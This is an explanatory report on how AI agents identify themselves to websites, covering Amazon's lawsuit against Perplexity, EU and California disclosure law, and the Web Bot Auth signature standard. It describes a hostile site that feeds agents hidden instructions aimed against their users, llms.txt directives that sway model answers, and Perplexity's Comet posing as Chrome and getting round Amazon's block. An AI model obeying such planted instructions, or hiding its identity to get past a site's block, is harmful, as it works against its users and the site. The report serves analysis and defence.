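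Time labels each advertisement it serves to agents as "sponsored content" and names the client in the label, according to Digiday's *Time has started serving ads to AI agents*. The Media Copilot's *What TIME learned from a month of selling ads to bots* (2026) reports that Perplexity nevertheless called the advertisements deceptive. Time's chief operating officer, Mark Howard, replied that they are the most transparent way to present the information to an AI crawler. The label supports Howard's claim, but it reaches the user only if the agent passes it on. Lane adds that AI systems often store a long page in pieces, and a piece from the middle of an advertisement would contain the bank's marketing and Time's name as the source, but not the label.

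It is unclear whether the advertisements change what AI systems tell people, but PARALLAX tested a related practice. Some sites publish a file called llms.txt, a guide to the site for AI systems, and about 70 of them use it to tell models how to describe the site or which of its products to recommend. PARALLAX put 118 questions to six models, with and without these directives. Models agreed with a directive in 50% of answers when they could not see it and 57% when they could. Warning them not to trust text from the web left the effect almost unchanged. The result suggests that a page written for AI readers can influence an agent, although this is not cloaking, because anyone can read llms.txt.

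### Can a hostile site single out agents?

In *A Whole New World*, Zychlinski (2025) describes how a website that recognises agents can show people a harmless page and give agents a version with instructions that work against their users. Security scanners may miss the attack because the site can show them the harmless page too. Zychlinski built one such site and visited it with a coding tool running on one model each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The attack succeeded with all three.

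The experiment shows that such an attack is possible, but not how often it would work now. It used a single test site and a single tool, and the models date from 2025. None of the agent-only text that PARALLAX describes on popular sites was an attack of this kind, though one would not expect many there. PARALLAX also could not imitate a verified agent, so it would have missed any pages that sites reserve for visitors whose identity they have confirmed.

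An agent that declares itself is an easier target, but staying silent offers only limited protection, because sites can often recognise agents by fingerprinting. Zychlinski recommends that agents vary their technical traces to blend in with human visitors. This would make them harder to attack, but also harder for honest websites to identify. He also suggests a defence that does not require an agent to hide what it is. The agent is divided in two, so that the part that reads web pages has few powers and passes only structured data to the part that makes decisions.

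PARALLAX proposes a check in which an operator fetches the page a second time as an ordinary browser and flags any text that appears only in the agent's version. This would expose sponsored text like Time's as well as hidden instructions. But an operator whose agents declare themselves would also have to make some undeclared visits, and the check would be hard to use on pages that exist only for one customer, such as a basket or an account.

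### Do agents pay different prices?

There appears to be no published audit of whether shops give agents different prices or offers from those they give people. PARALLAX does not settle the question, because it skipped search pages and shopping baskets, and its text comparison can miss a changed price. PARALLAX lists prices among the things a future version should examine.

Shops sometimes charge people different prices for the same thing. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes how Princeton Review charged between $6,600 and $8,400 for online tutoring, depending on where in the United States the customer lived. Customers in areas with many Asian residents were 1.8 times as likely to see higher prices, regardless of income, though the company probably did not intend this. A shop that knows a visitor is an agent could use that to set prices,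 just as it could use a postcode.

Research on commerce between agents has so far dealt with other questions. *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents* (2026) studies personalised pricing in theory, with software representing both the buyer and the seller. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) simulates a shop in which one seller uses AI to rewrite a product description for AI buyers. Neither paper measures what real shops charge.

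A shop might offer a lower price to an agent that declares itself because it expects the agent to compare many sellers, or a higher one because it expects the user not to check. An audit could adapt PARALLAX's method by sending the same agent to the same product with and without a declaration, between repeated visits as an ordinary customer. It would have to compare final totals, since discounts and delivery charges may appear only at checkout.

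## Does the law require an agent to identify itself?

No general rule in American or European law appears to require an agent to tell a website what it is. Some laws require disclosure to people, and websites set their own requirements in their terms of use. *Amazon v. Perplexity* is the leading case about agents that don't identify themselves. It concerns Perplexity's Comet browser, whose built-in agent (the "Assistant") can shop on Amazon from the user's account.

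### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

According to *Tool or Intruder* (2026), a case summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to send a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), written by Amazon's lawyer, gives Amazon's account. Amazon noticed the agent in early August 2025 and found that Comet was presenting itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent and blocked the agent when Perplexity refused. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a new version that got around the block.

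Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025) quotes the complaint's demands that Perplexity be transparent when it uses its agent in Amazon's store and that it respect Amazon's right to limit what the agent does in customers' accounts. Transparency would make those limits much easier to enforce.

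The lawsuit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law. The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization and lets victims sue for damages. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that restrains one side until the court decides the case. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon", Courthouse News reports. She read the law to mean that customers could not let an agent into their own accounts if Amazon objected.

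The order barred Perplexity from using agents in Amazon's protected systems and required it to destroy the data it had obtained there, according to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*. The order never took effect, because Chesney delayed it for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the appeals court put it on hold on 17 March, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

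### Why the appeals court sided with Perplexity

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, cancelled the injunction on 4 August 2026. It held that Amazon was unlikely to win because the user, and not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. This conclusion depended on how the Assistant works:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find or buy something on Amazon.
2. The Assistant takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
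3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions for navigating the site.
4. The user's browser follows the instructions, and only the browser communicates with Amazon.

According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, the court took "access" to mean entering a computer system itself. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorization, and the court read that word as covering people and companies but not software. The court therefore treated the Assistant as a tool that the user had used to enter Amazon's system. It did not have to decide whether Perplexity's silence made the access unauthorized.

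Two earlier cases reached different results. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a company was liable after its own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a browser extension that passively collected data already on the user's computer did not access Meta's servers. The Assistant was more active than the extension, but the court considered the cases relevantly similar because Perplexity's servers did not communicate directly with Amazon's.

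The court also relied on the rule of lenity, under which judges resolve doubts about a criminal law in favour of the accused. If using the Assistant without Amazon's consent were hacking, Amazon's customers might be criminals too. The court limited its decision, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). On 10 September the Ninth Circuit rejected another request from Amazon and left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026).

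A court might rule differently on an agent that runs wholly on its operator's servers. OpenAI's cloud browser, for example, contacts websites from OpenAI's computers, so a court could more easily find that OpenAI itself accesses the site. The ruling therefore gives operators a legal reason to run their agents on users' computers, where few agents identify themselves.

The decision still allows Amazon to sue on other grounds, including breach of contract and torts such as interfering with someone's property. The court was also only predicting who would win, based on the evidence so far. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint, which accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with how Perplexity's own servers behaved. If Amazon proved that Perplexity's servers did contact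 Amazon's, the August ruling would lose its main factual basis. No court appears to have ruled on the amended complaint yet.

### Should the website or the user decide?

Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which work openly with the restaurants whose meals they sell. It told Bloomberg that agents should likewise operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part. Kaba writes that Amazon has spent billions of dollars on its store, and that an agent may make the store worse for customers by choosing a poor price or by not offering to add an item to an existing delivery.

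Security is a better reason for Amazon to want agents to identify themselves, because the Assistant works inside customers' signed-in accounts. Kaba cites reports that attackers could make Comet steal data, and that Comet would ask its user for banking details on an obvious phishing site. If attackers hijacked an agent that identified itself, Amazon could use its declarations to find the affected accounts, though declarations would not expose criminals' own bots, since the criminals would lie. The appeals court did not think these dangers justified an injunction. According to Cooley, it found the security concerns unconvincing and the evidence about prices and products weak and abstract.

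Perplexity responds that customers may choose their own tools. In a blog post quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), the company accused Amazon of using "legal threats and intimidation to block innovation". Several organisations that defend civil liberties or an open internet also asked the appeals court to reverse the injunction. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, supported the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), and the ACLU filed its *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) jointly with the Knight First Amendment Institute.

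The case for user choice is that people have always reached websites through software they choose. Screen readers speak the page aloud, translators rewrite it and ad blockers remove parts of it. If such tools needed a website's permission, the website could exclude any that competed with its products or reduced its advertising income. The Ninth Circuit gave some weight to this concern, writing that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (quoted in MediaPost).

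This argument supports letting people use agents more than it supports letting agents hide what they are. A customer could choose Comet, and Comet could still identify itself to Amazon. But Amazon has asked for both identification and the right to refuse agents, so a user whose agent complies may be unable to use it on Amazon. A rule could separate the two questions by requiring agents to identify themselves while limiting the grounds on which sites could refuse them. Neither the court's ruling nor Amazon's terms do this.

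### What websites can require by contract

Amazon's Conditions of Use require agents to identify themselves, according to Kaba. Amazon's agreement with its sellers has contained a similar rule since March 2026, and it also requires a seller's agent to stop when Amazon asks. Other companies prohibit agents that don't have their permission. For example, since February 2026, eBay's user agreement has listed "buy-for-me agents" among the automated tools it bans.

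A website that sues under such terms has to show that the defendant agreed to them. The agent provisions in Amazon's conditions apply to people who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", and IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* reads them as addressed to Amazon's users and not to companies such as Perplexity. If so, the customer is the one who breaks the contract. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that its ruling does not stop Amazon from regulating access through terms for its users.

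A company can defeat a hacking claim and still be liable for breach of contract. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting public data from LinkedIn was not access without authorization. According to Ropes & Gray, the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by collecting data and using fake profiles, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

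Amazon used its terms against Meta in September 2026, after Meta declined its request to remove Amazon from Muse, Meta's new assistant. On the evening of 20 September, people who sent Muse to shop on Amazon began to see a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon objected that Meta had not told it Muse would visit the store, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and that it appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that users put their passwords and payment methods in secure storage, where Muse can use them but cannot see them.

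Manic (2026) points out in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say* that Muse had no user-agent name for Amazon to list in robots.txt, the usual notice to automated visitors. Amazon evidently recognised the agent anyway, and blocked it even though it did not identify itself.

The notice reminded customers that they had agreed to the conditions, but a user may not know whether their agent identifies itself and probably has not read the terms of every site it visits. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman warns that such contractual barriers could expose people to serious legal risk for ordinary activities. He also sees merit in Amazon's position, because the company stated its wishes clearly and websites need some power to keep out hostile visitors.

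### When must an agent tell a person that it is AI?

The European Union's AI Act and California's bot law both protect people from mistaking software for a human, but neither gives websites a general right to know which visitors are agents.

Article 50(1) of the AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers AI systems intended to interact directly with people. The provider (usually the operator, in the case of an agent) must design the system so that those people learn they are dealing with AI by the first interaction at the latest. This does not apply where it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, or to some systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crimes. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

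Suppose an agent fills in the order form for the glucose test strips. The shop's software receives the form, checks it and takes payment, so the agent has not interacted directly with a person. Article 50(1) therefore probably does not apply, even if an employee later reads the address while packing the parcel. It probably does apply if the agent opens a chat with the shop's pharmacist or telephones the shop, because the pharmacist is then in direct contact with an AI system. It makes no difference that the agent works for the customer.

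A free-text box on a form is harder to classify. If the agent writes "please leave the parcel with a neighbour", the message is for a person, but there is no conversation. An operator could avoid the doubt by having the agent say it is an automated assistant whenever it writes to someone who may reply. This would satisfy Article 50(1), which does not require the agent to name its operator or user.

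California's bot law, in force since July 2019, is narrower because it depends on intent. It prohibits using a bot to communicate online with someone in California with the intent to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. The purpose must also be to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Someone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

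An agent that places an honest order on a shop's website would not break the law. The shop could argue that the agent is communicating with a person, because the law defines "person" to include companies, but the agent does not deceive the shop about the content of the order. An agent bargaining for a used bicycle might break the law if it posed as a human buyer and invented a better offer from another seller. The law does not cover most agents that don't disclose that they are agents, including one that identifies itself as Chrome and then buys exactly what it says it wants to buy.

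### Must the seller know who is buying?

A shop may care less about the software than about the customer behind it. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, has long allowed a buyer to stay hidden. In this body of law the "agent" is a person or company that represents someone else, called the principal. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, distinguishes three situations:

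| What the seller knows | Name for the principal | Who is normally bound by the contract |
|---|---|---|
| The representative is buying for Ms Jones | Disclosed | Ms Jones and the seller |
| The representative is buying for someone, but not for whom | Unidentified | Ms Jones, the representative and the seller |
| Nothing: the representative seems to be buying for itself | Undisclosed | Ms Jones, the representative and the seller |

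The seller therefore has no general right to learn the principal's name. But a representative who conceals the name is personally bound by the contract, so the seller can demand payment from the party it thought it was dealing with.

A seller who cares about the buyer's identity can write a contract that excludes hidden principals, as a non-transferable ticket does. Under the *Restatement*, the seller can also cancel if the representative falsely denied acting for anyone and either the representative or the principal had notice that the seller would have refused to deal with the principal. In the English case *Said v Butt* (1920), a theatre had refused to admit a man to a first night, so he sent a friend to buy the ticket. The court found no contract between him and the theatre. In another English case, *Dyster v Randall* (1926), a buyer whom the seller distrusted bought land through someone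 else. The court enforced that sale because the buyer's identity was not important to the contract and nobody had lied about it.

These rules do not fit an AI agent well, because software cannot owe money or appear in court. The *Restatement* treats a computer program as a tool of the person who uses it, much as the Ninth Circuit later treated the Assistant. If an AI agent orders test strips from the user's own account and gives the user's name, the user is the buyer, and the seller knows whom to bill even if it does not know that software placed the order.

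The rule on undisclosed principals matters more when the operator buys in its own name. According to Kaba, Perplexity did something like this in 2024, when its "Buy with Pro" service ordered goods for customers through a small number of Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Under ordinary agency principles, the purchases would have bound both Perplexity, as the apparent buyer, and its customers. Kaba complains that customers could have had trouble returning goods, and writes that Perplexity agreed to stop.

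Sellers need someone responsible for a purchase more often than they need the user's name. An operator that accepts liability for the purchase can keep its user's identity private while still protecting the seller. A seller dealing with an agent whose user and operator are both unknown has no such protection and would be sensible to require payment in advance.

### Who is responsible for the personal data?

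When an agent gives a shop personal data, European law may place duties on the operator, the shop and sometimes the user. Most of these duties fall on the "controller", which the GDPR defines as whoever decides why and how to process the data. A "processor" handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties.

Someone who uses an agent for private shopping normally has no duties under the GDPR, because the regulation exempts purely personal or household activities. This exemption covers the user even if the agent reads a mailbox that contains other people's data, such as letters from a former spouse. It does not cover the company that supplies the agent. If the company decides what the agent reads from the mailbox, how long to keep the data or whether to train models on it, the company is likely to be a controller for those activities.

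The household exemption does not cover a business that uses an agent to buy supplies. The business will usually be the controller and the operator its processor, bound by contract to act only on the business's instructions. A processor that decides the purposes of processing for itself becomes a controller for that processing. It is unsettled whether an operator becomes a controller when its agent, without instruction, gives a supplier more information than the order requires.

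The shop is a controller for the data it records and uses, including details it never requested. If the agent mentions the user's divorce in the search bar, the shop still needs a legal basis to keep that information for advertising, and it must keep no more than its purpose requires. For health data, it also needs one of a short list of special justifications, such as explicit consent.

Different parties can therefore be responsible for the data at different stages. In *Fashion ID* (2019), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a retailer whose website had Facebook's "Like" button was jointly responsible for collecting visitors' data and sending them to Facebook, but not for what Facebook did with them afterwards. By analogy, an operator might be responsible for its agent's disclosure to the shop, while the shop alone would be responsible for selling the information on.

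Britain's Information Commissioner's Office took a similar view of operators and business users in its *Tech futures* report of January 2026. It said that organisations remain responsible for data protection in the agentic systems they develop, deploy or build into their services, however independently the software acts. The regulator also said that agents make it difficult to divide roles between controllers and processors, since one task may involve a model developer, an operator, several tools and another company's agent. Under the GDPR, someone harmed by a breach can claim for all of the damage from any controller or processor responsible for part of it, without first working out everyone else's role. That controller or processor can then recover the others' shares from them.

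## How can an agent prove which company operates it?

A seller who wants to hold an operator responsible for its agent must first know who the operator is. A name in the user-agent string doesn't prove this, because anyone can type one. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard under which operators sign their agents' requests so that websites can check who sent them. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the current draft. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google are writing it for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards.

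### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth applies HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing web requests that the IETF published in 2024. If an agent wants to look at test strips in an online shop, it works like this:

1. The operator creates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a key directory, a short file at a standard location on its website.
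3. The agent's software writes out selected parts of its request, such as the shop's name and the page it wants, and uses the private key to compute a signature from that text.
4. The agent sends the request with three extra headers, which contain the signature, a list of what it covers and the operator's web address.
5. The shop or its intermediary fetches the key directory from that address and finds the right key. It can save a copy for later requests.
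6. It writes out the same parts of the request as they arrived and uses the public key to check that the signature matches.

The shop and the operator don't need to have been in contact before. An operator could instead agree on a secret password with each website, but Meunier and Major consider this impractical with more than a few partners.

An abridged request might look like this:

```
GET /test-strips
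Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="operator.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "@method" "@path"
    "signature-agent";key="sig1");
    created=1800000000; expires=1800000060;
    keyid="k3Xb..."; nonce="q7Rk..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:hT4v...:
```

The first two lines are part of any web request and name the page and the shop. The rest belongs to the signature. A real request would give the operator's full address, including the "https" prefix.

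| Field | Meaning | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | The operator's address, where the shop can find its public keys | Yes |
| Signature-Input | The list of what the agent signed, with details of the signature | Yes |
| sig1 | A label that links the three headers, since a request can carry several signatures | Yes |
| @authority | The shop's name | Yes, unless the agent signs the full page address |
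| @method | The type of request: GET asks for a page, while POST usually submits a form | No |
| @path | The page | No |
| signature-agent | The operator's address again, included in the signed text so that nobody can replace it | Yes |
| created, expires | When the signature starts and stops being valid, in seconds since the start of 1970 | Yes |
| keyid | A code computed from the public key, which tells the shop which key to use | Yes |
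| nonce | A random value that the agent uses only once | No |
| tag | A fixed label for Web Bot Auth signatures | Yes |
| Signature | The signature itself | Yes |

The check can also be inconclusive, for example because the operator's directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise websites to keep such requests separate from those with a false signature and to judge them by other means. They add that a website learns nothing about the sender from an unsigned request, which may come from a person or an agent.

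### Can someone reuse a copied signature?

Anyone who sees a signed request, for instance in a leaked server log, can copy its signature into a request of their own, which is called a replay. The copy works only at the same shop, because the signature covers the shop's name. But if the agent signs only the required fields, the signature works for any page and any type of request at that shop until it expires.

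Signing the method and the page narrows this considerably but does not protect the contents of a form, so a signature copied from an order for one box of test strips would also be valid for an order for fifty. To prevent that, the agent has to add a digest, a short code computed from the form's contents, and sign it too. The draft does not require a digest, since most automated requests only ask for pages. Someone with a copied signature would normally still need the user's login or a way to pay to buy anything, but the shop would mistake them for the operator's agent.

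Expiry times limit how long a copied signature is useful. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours, which is a long time for a single request. The signature in the example lasts one minute, which is also the default in software by Shivdeep Singh, a developer at Airlock Protocol (Singh, 2026, *Hosted Key Directories for Web Bot Auth*).

A nonce can prevent replays if the shop records each one until the signature expires and rejects any request that repeats it. This is harder for a large website, because all its servers have to share an up-to-date record. The draft lets each website decide whether to check nonces for replay, and Singh found no service that did, so the main protection for now is a short expiry time.

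### What does a valid signature prove?

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key for a public key in the operator's directory signed those parts of the request. The shop still has to know who owns the directory's address. This is easy with chatgpt.com, but a fraudster could register a similar name, publish a key there and produce valid signatures. An operator that a shop has blocked could also start again at a new address. Meunier and Major do not try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest operators that want websites to recognise them.

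Public keys are also easy to copy. At a meeting in November 2025, according to minutes published by the IETF (2025), Jonathan Hoyland warned that anyone can host anyone else's public key at their own address. Copying OpenAI's public key would not let a fraudster sign as OpenAI, which would take the private key. But a fraudster could exploit a shop that saves keys without recording where each came from:

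1. The fraudster signs a request that gives his own address, and the shop saves his key.
2. He signs a second request with the same key but gives OpenAI's address.
3. The shop finds the key among those it has saved, confirms the signature and attributes the request to OpenAI.

OpenAI could not detect this, because the shop would never contact OpenAI's directory. The draft therefore requires websites to look up the key and the address together.

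A valid signature does not show that an agent means well. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026) points out that a verified agent could copy a shop's entire catalogue, and that an operator could behave well for six months and then change its business. The article compares signatures to the padlock in a browser, which shows that a connection goes to the named website, not that the website is honest. Prosopo sells bot detection, so it has an interest in arguing that signatures are not enough, but Meunier and Major also leave the question of trust to each website.

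The signature doesn't prove that the user agreed to anything, because the operator's software can sign a request without the user's approval. Proof of the user's permission has to come from somewhere else. The signature also doesn't show which AI model is running, because an operator can replace the model and keep the key.

Anyone who steals the operator's private key can sign as the operator. The operator can remove the matching public key from its directory, but the draft provides no way to notify websites that have saved a copy. The draft's sample directory lets websites keep a copy for a day, so the thief could continue to impersonate the operator for up to a day after the operator removed the key.

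### How do signatures compare with older methods?

| Method | How the shop checks the visitor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| User-agent string | It reads the name in the request | Anyone can copy the name |
| Address list | It looks for the visitor's network address in a list from the operator | Lists go out of date, and cloud customers often share or rent addresses |
| Reverse DNS lookup | It looks up the name registered for the visitor's network address, then checks that this name leads back to the same address | It takes extra lookups, and the operator must control the names registered for its addresses |
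| Signature | It checks the signature with the operator's public key | The operator must protect its private key and keep its directory online |

Signatures have practical advantages besides being hard to forge. An operator can move its agent to another data centre without losing the agent's identity. It also doesn't have to buy its own block of network addresses, which Meunier and Major describe as expensive and slow to set up. The agent can identify itself in the signature while keeping Chrome's user-agent string, which some websites need to display properly. OpenAI's agent did this in 2025.

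Few agents sign their requests yet, so Meunier and Major expect websites to keep using address lists and reverse DNS during the transition to signatures.

### One key for the operator or one for each user?

If an operator signs for all its users with one key, a shop can learn from the signature only that the visitor is one of that operator's agents. The more users the operator has, the less this reveals about any of them. Cookies, network addresses and logins can still identify the user, but the signature adds nothing to what they reveal.

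A separate key for each user works like a permanent customer number that every website can read. Suppose the user who buys test strips has their own key and gives the shop a name and address. The same agent later compares life insurance on another site without giving a name. If the two companies compare records, or use the same intermediary, they can match the visits by the key, and the insurance site could learn the visitor's name and what they bought. Deleting cookies or changing network address would not prevent this.

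Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to a particular person exposes personal information and makes tracking possible. A key that represents a company or a role avoids this. They also recommend avoiding long-lived, globally unique key identifiers unless strictly necessary, and not signing information that could link a user's activity in different settings. According to the draft's list of changes, they removed the formal words that mark requirements and recommendations from the warning about personal keys, so it now describes the danger without telling operators to avoid it.

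The draft also recommends that each automated client have its own key pair, so that websites can attribute its requests. Operators can follow both this and the privacy advice if "client" means a product, such as OpenAI's cloud browser, but not easily if it means each user's copy of an agent.

Changing keys regularly, which the draft also recommends, does not stop a website from linking a user's past and future visits if each user has a separate directory address. Websites recognise a signer by this address so that an operator can change keys and still be recognised.

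Websites have a reason to prefer a separate key for each user. If one user abuses a shop through an agent with a shared key, the shop cannot use the signature to block that user alone, and blocking the key would also block everyone else who shares it. The shop could instead send the operator a copy of the signed request and ask it to find the user in its records. The shop would not learn the user's identity, but it would depend on the operator to investigate.

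A shared key is also hard to use safely when the agent runs on the user's computer. If every copy of the program contained the operator's private key, anyone who extracted it could sign as the operator. Giving each copy its own key solves this, but makes each user recognisable. The operator could keep the key on its own servers and sign each request there, but it would then learn at least which websites the agent visits. Many operators receive this information anyway because their models process the pages, so signing on the server may reveal little more about their users.

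### What would an agent's public profile contain?

A signature identifies an address, but the shop may also want to know what the agent does and whom to contact about it. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a Signature Agent Card, a public file in which the operator describes its agent. The October 2026 version has these fields:

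| Field | What it contains |
|---|---|
| client_id | The card's own web address, which also identifies the agent |
| client_name | The agent's name |
| client_uri | A page about what the agent does and how it handles the data it fetches |
| logo_uri | The address of a logo |
| contacts | Ways to reach the operator, usually email addresses |
| jwks_uri or jwks | The location of the public keys, or the keys themselves |
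| expected-user-agent | The user-agent strings that the agent sends |
| rfc9309-product-token | The name that websites should use for the agent in robots.txt |
| rfc9309-compliance | Whether the agent claims to obey robots.txt (if left out, the answer is no) |
| trigger | "Fetcher" if a user starts the request, or "crawler" if the agent works through websites on its own |
| purpose | What the operator will use the data for, such as search |
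| targeted-content | The kind of material the agent looks for |
| rate-control | How a website can slow the agent down |
| rate-expectation | How many requests a website should expect |
| known-urls | Pages the agent predictably visits |
| ips_uri | The location of a list of the agent's network addresses |

Nearly all the fields are optional. Some websites now block users' agents along with training crawlers, and the "trigger" field could help them tell the two apart. However, it doesn't distinguish an agent that reads a page from one that buys something, which matters more to a shop.

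The card contains only the operator's own claims. A website can confirm who published the card, but not that the agent obeys robots.txt or uses the data only for search. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore say that websites must not treat such claims as verified behaviour. They also describe registries, which are lists of cards that a website can download, but do not specify who should run them.

A card has no fields for the user's name, the user's permission or the agent's instructions, so a card for a large company's agent should reveal little about any user. A card for an agent that serves one person could reveal much more, because its contact address might be that person's email and its "targeted-content" might be diabetes supplies. The proposal's privacy section, which is marked as unfinished, covers only the records that registries keep of who downloads their lists.

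### What about operators without a website?

Web Bot Auth is easiest for companies that already run a reliable website. Many individuals and small businesses run agents from home connections or temporary cloud machines and have nowhere permanent to publish a key. But they have the most to gain from a signature, since websites don't recognise their IP addresses.

Singh proposes hosted key directories, in which one company publishes public keys for many small operators. Each operator keeps its own private key, so someone who broke into the host could not steal the keys and sign as the operators. Before publishing a key, the host asks the operator to sign a random value to prove that it has the matching private key. A cloud platform could instead sign requests for every agent it hosts. This would be less work for the operator, but the agent would lose its identity if it moved to another platform.

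If all the operators share one directory, one abusive operator could get the rest blocked. Singh reports that at least one widely used verification service treats all the keys in a directory as belonging to a single agent. He recommends giving each operator a separate address under the host's domain. He also suggests that websites keep saved copies of a directory for only a few minutes, so that a key stops working soon after the host removes it.

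A shop would have to trust the host's checks. Singh lists three levels a host might offer: the operator has the key, it also controls a particular domain, or the host has also verified the operator's legal identity. Someone who wants to sue over a bad order would need the third level. An operator could still appear under a pseudonym in the public directory while the host knew its real name. Singh acknowledges a conflict between accountability and operators' privacy but does not resolve it.

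The host might also learn where people's agents go. If an operator is one person with one agent, the host can see which shops fetch that person's key, unless an intermediary fetches it for them. Because saved copies would last only minutes, shops would fetch the key often, and the host could collect a fairly detailed history of the person's visits. Meunier and Major advise directories not to log personal information from such requests, but a user has no obvious way to check that directories comply.

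### Who uses Web Bot Auth?

OpenAI and Google already sign some of their agents' requests. Cloudflare, Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel are among the services that check signatures, according to the online guide *web-bot-auth*. Smaller companies sell related tools. AgentLair's *Web Bot Auth* documentation, for example, describes a service that gives each agent its own key at a public address. If a customer has only one agent, services could use that key to link the customer's visits.

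Companies are using the method before the IETF has finished it. The IESG's *WG Action* (2025), a notice from the IETF's steering group, announced a working group on Web Bot Auth in October 2025. The group planned to submit its technical specifications for approval by April 2026, but it did not adopt the current draft until 1 September 2026, according to the revision history of the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026). The draft, which appears to be the latest version, is on the "standards track", so it could become an official standard, but its details may change first. The working group has not adopted the proposals for the Signature Agent Card and hosted directories.

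The unfinished standard already causes some incompatibility. The current draft requires agents to send the Signature-Agent header in a new format, but Singh found at least one major service that accepted only the older one. An agent that follows the latest draft exactly might therefore fail a check that an older agent would pass.

Some members of the working group doubted the whole approach. According to the minutes of the November 2025 meeting, several participants wanted to define the problem before discussing solutions, and Kevin O'Connor expected the overall effect on the web to be negative. The group has since considered a way for bots to authenticate anonymously, which Eric Rescorla presented as work in progress. That proposal and signed requests each had 40 minutes on the agenda for the July meeting (IETF, 2026).

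The group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, covers agents on websites meant mainly for people. It leaves out programming interfaces, communication between agents and any method of identifying the user. An operator could use similar signatures in those settings, but a shop that offers agents a separate interface would need another standard or its own rules for checking the signatures.

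## How can an agent show that it has its user's permission?

An operator's signature can show a shop whose agent is visiting, but not whether the user allowed the agent to buy anything. Many agents avoid having to prove permission by acting as the user. They type in the user's password or work in a browser where the user has already signed in, as Perplexity's Comet does on Amazon. The shop then treats every action on the account as the customer's own.

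South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, calls it impersonation when an agent signs in with its user's password. The paper, written for the OpenID Foundation, which publishes sign-in standards, warns that services often log an agent's actions exactly as if the user had performed them. If an agent orders fifty boxes of test strips instead of one, the shop's records show only that the order came from the customer's account, so the shop can't tell from them whether the customer or the agent made the mistake. The shop might recognise the agent from its clicks and timing, but those don't show what the user had allowed. A password also gives the agent more access than it needs, since an agent sent to buy one box could read old orders or change the delivery address.

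### How OAuth gives software limited access

OAuth is the usual method for letting one program into a user's account on another without sharing the password. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, use the example of an online calendar that reads a user's itinerary from an airline. In simplified form, it works like this:

1. The calendar sends the user to the airline's own sign-in page.
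2. The user signs in there and approves a specific request, such as reading the itinerary.
3. The airline gives the calendar an access token, a code that stands for this permission.
4. The calendar sends the token with each request, and the airline checks that the token is valid and covers what the calendar wants to do.

The token keeps working while the user is away. The permissions it covers are called its "scope". An extension called OpenID Connect adds an ID token, a signed record of who the user is. The ID token comes from an OpenID provider, a company such as Google that signs people in to other websites.

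An agent can take the calendar's place in this example. South finds that OAuth works well for agents when one organisation controls all the services and the user is there to approve access. Other cases are harder, according to *AI Identity* (2026), because OAuth is designed for a person who consents on the spot and one program that then contacts one service, whereas an agent may act hours later and call several services in a row. Developers who use OAuth unchanged end up letting the agent reuse the user's own token, or giving it a permanent key with broad powers. An agent that clicks through a shop's ordinary web pages bypasses OAuth.

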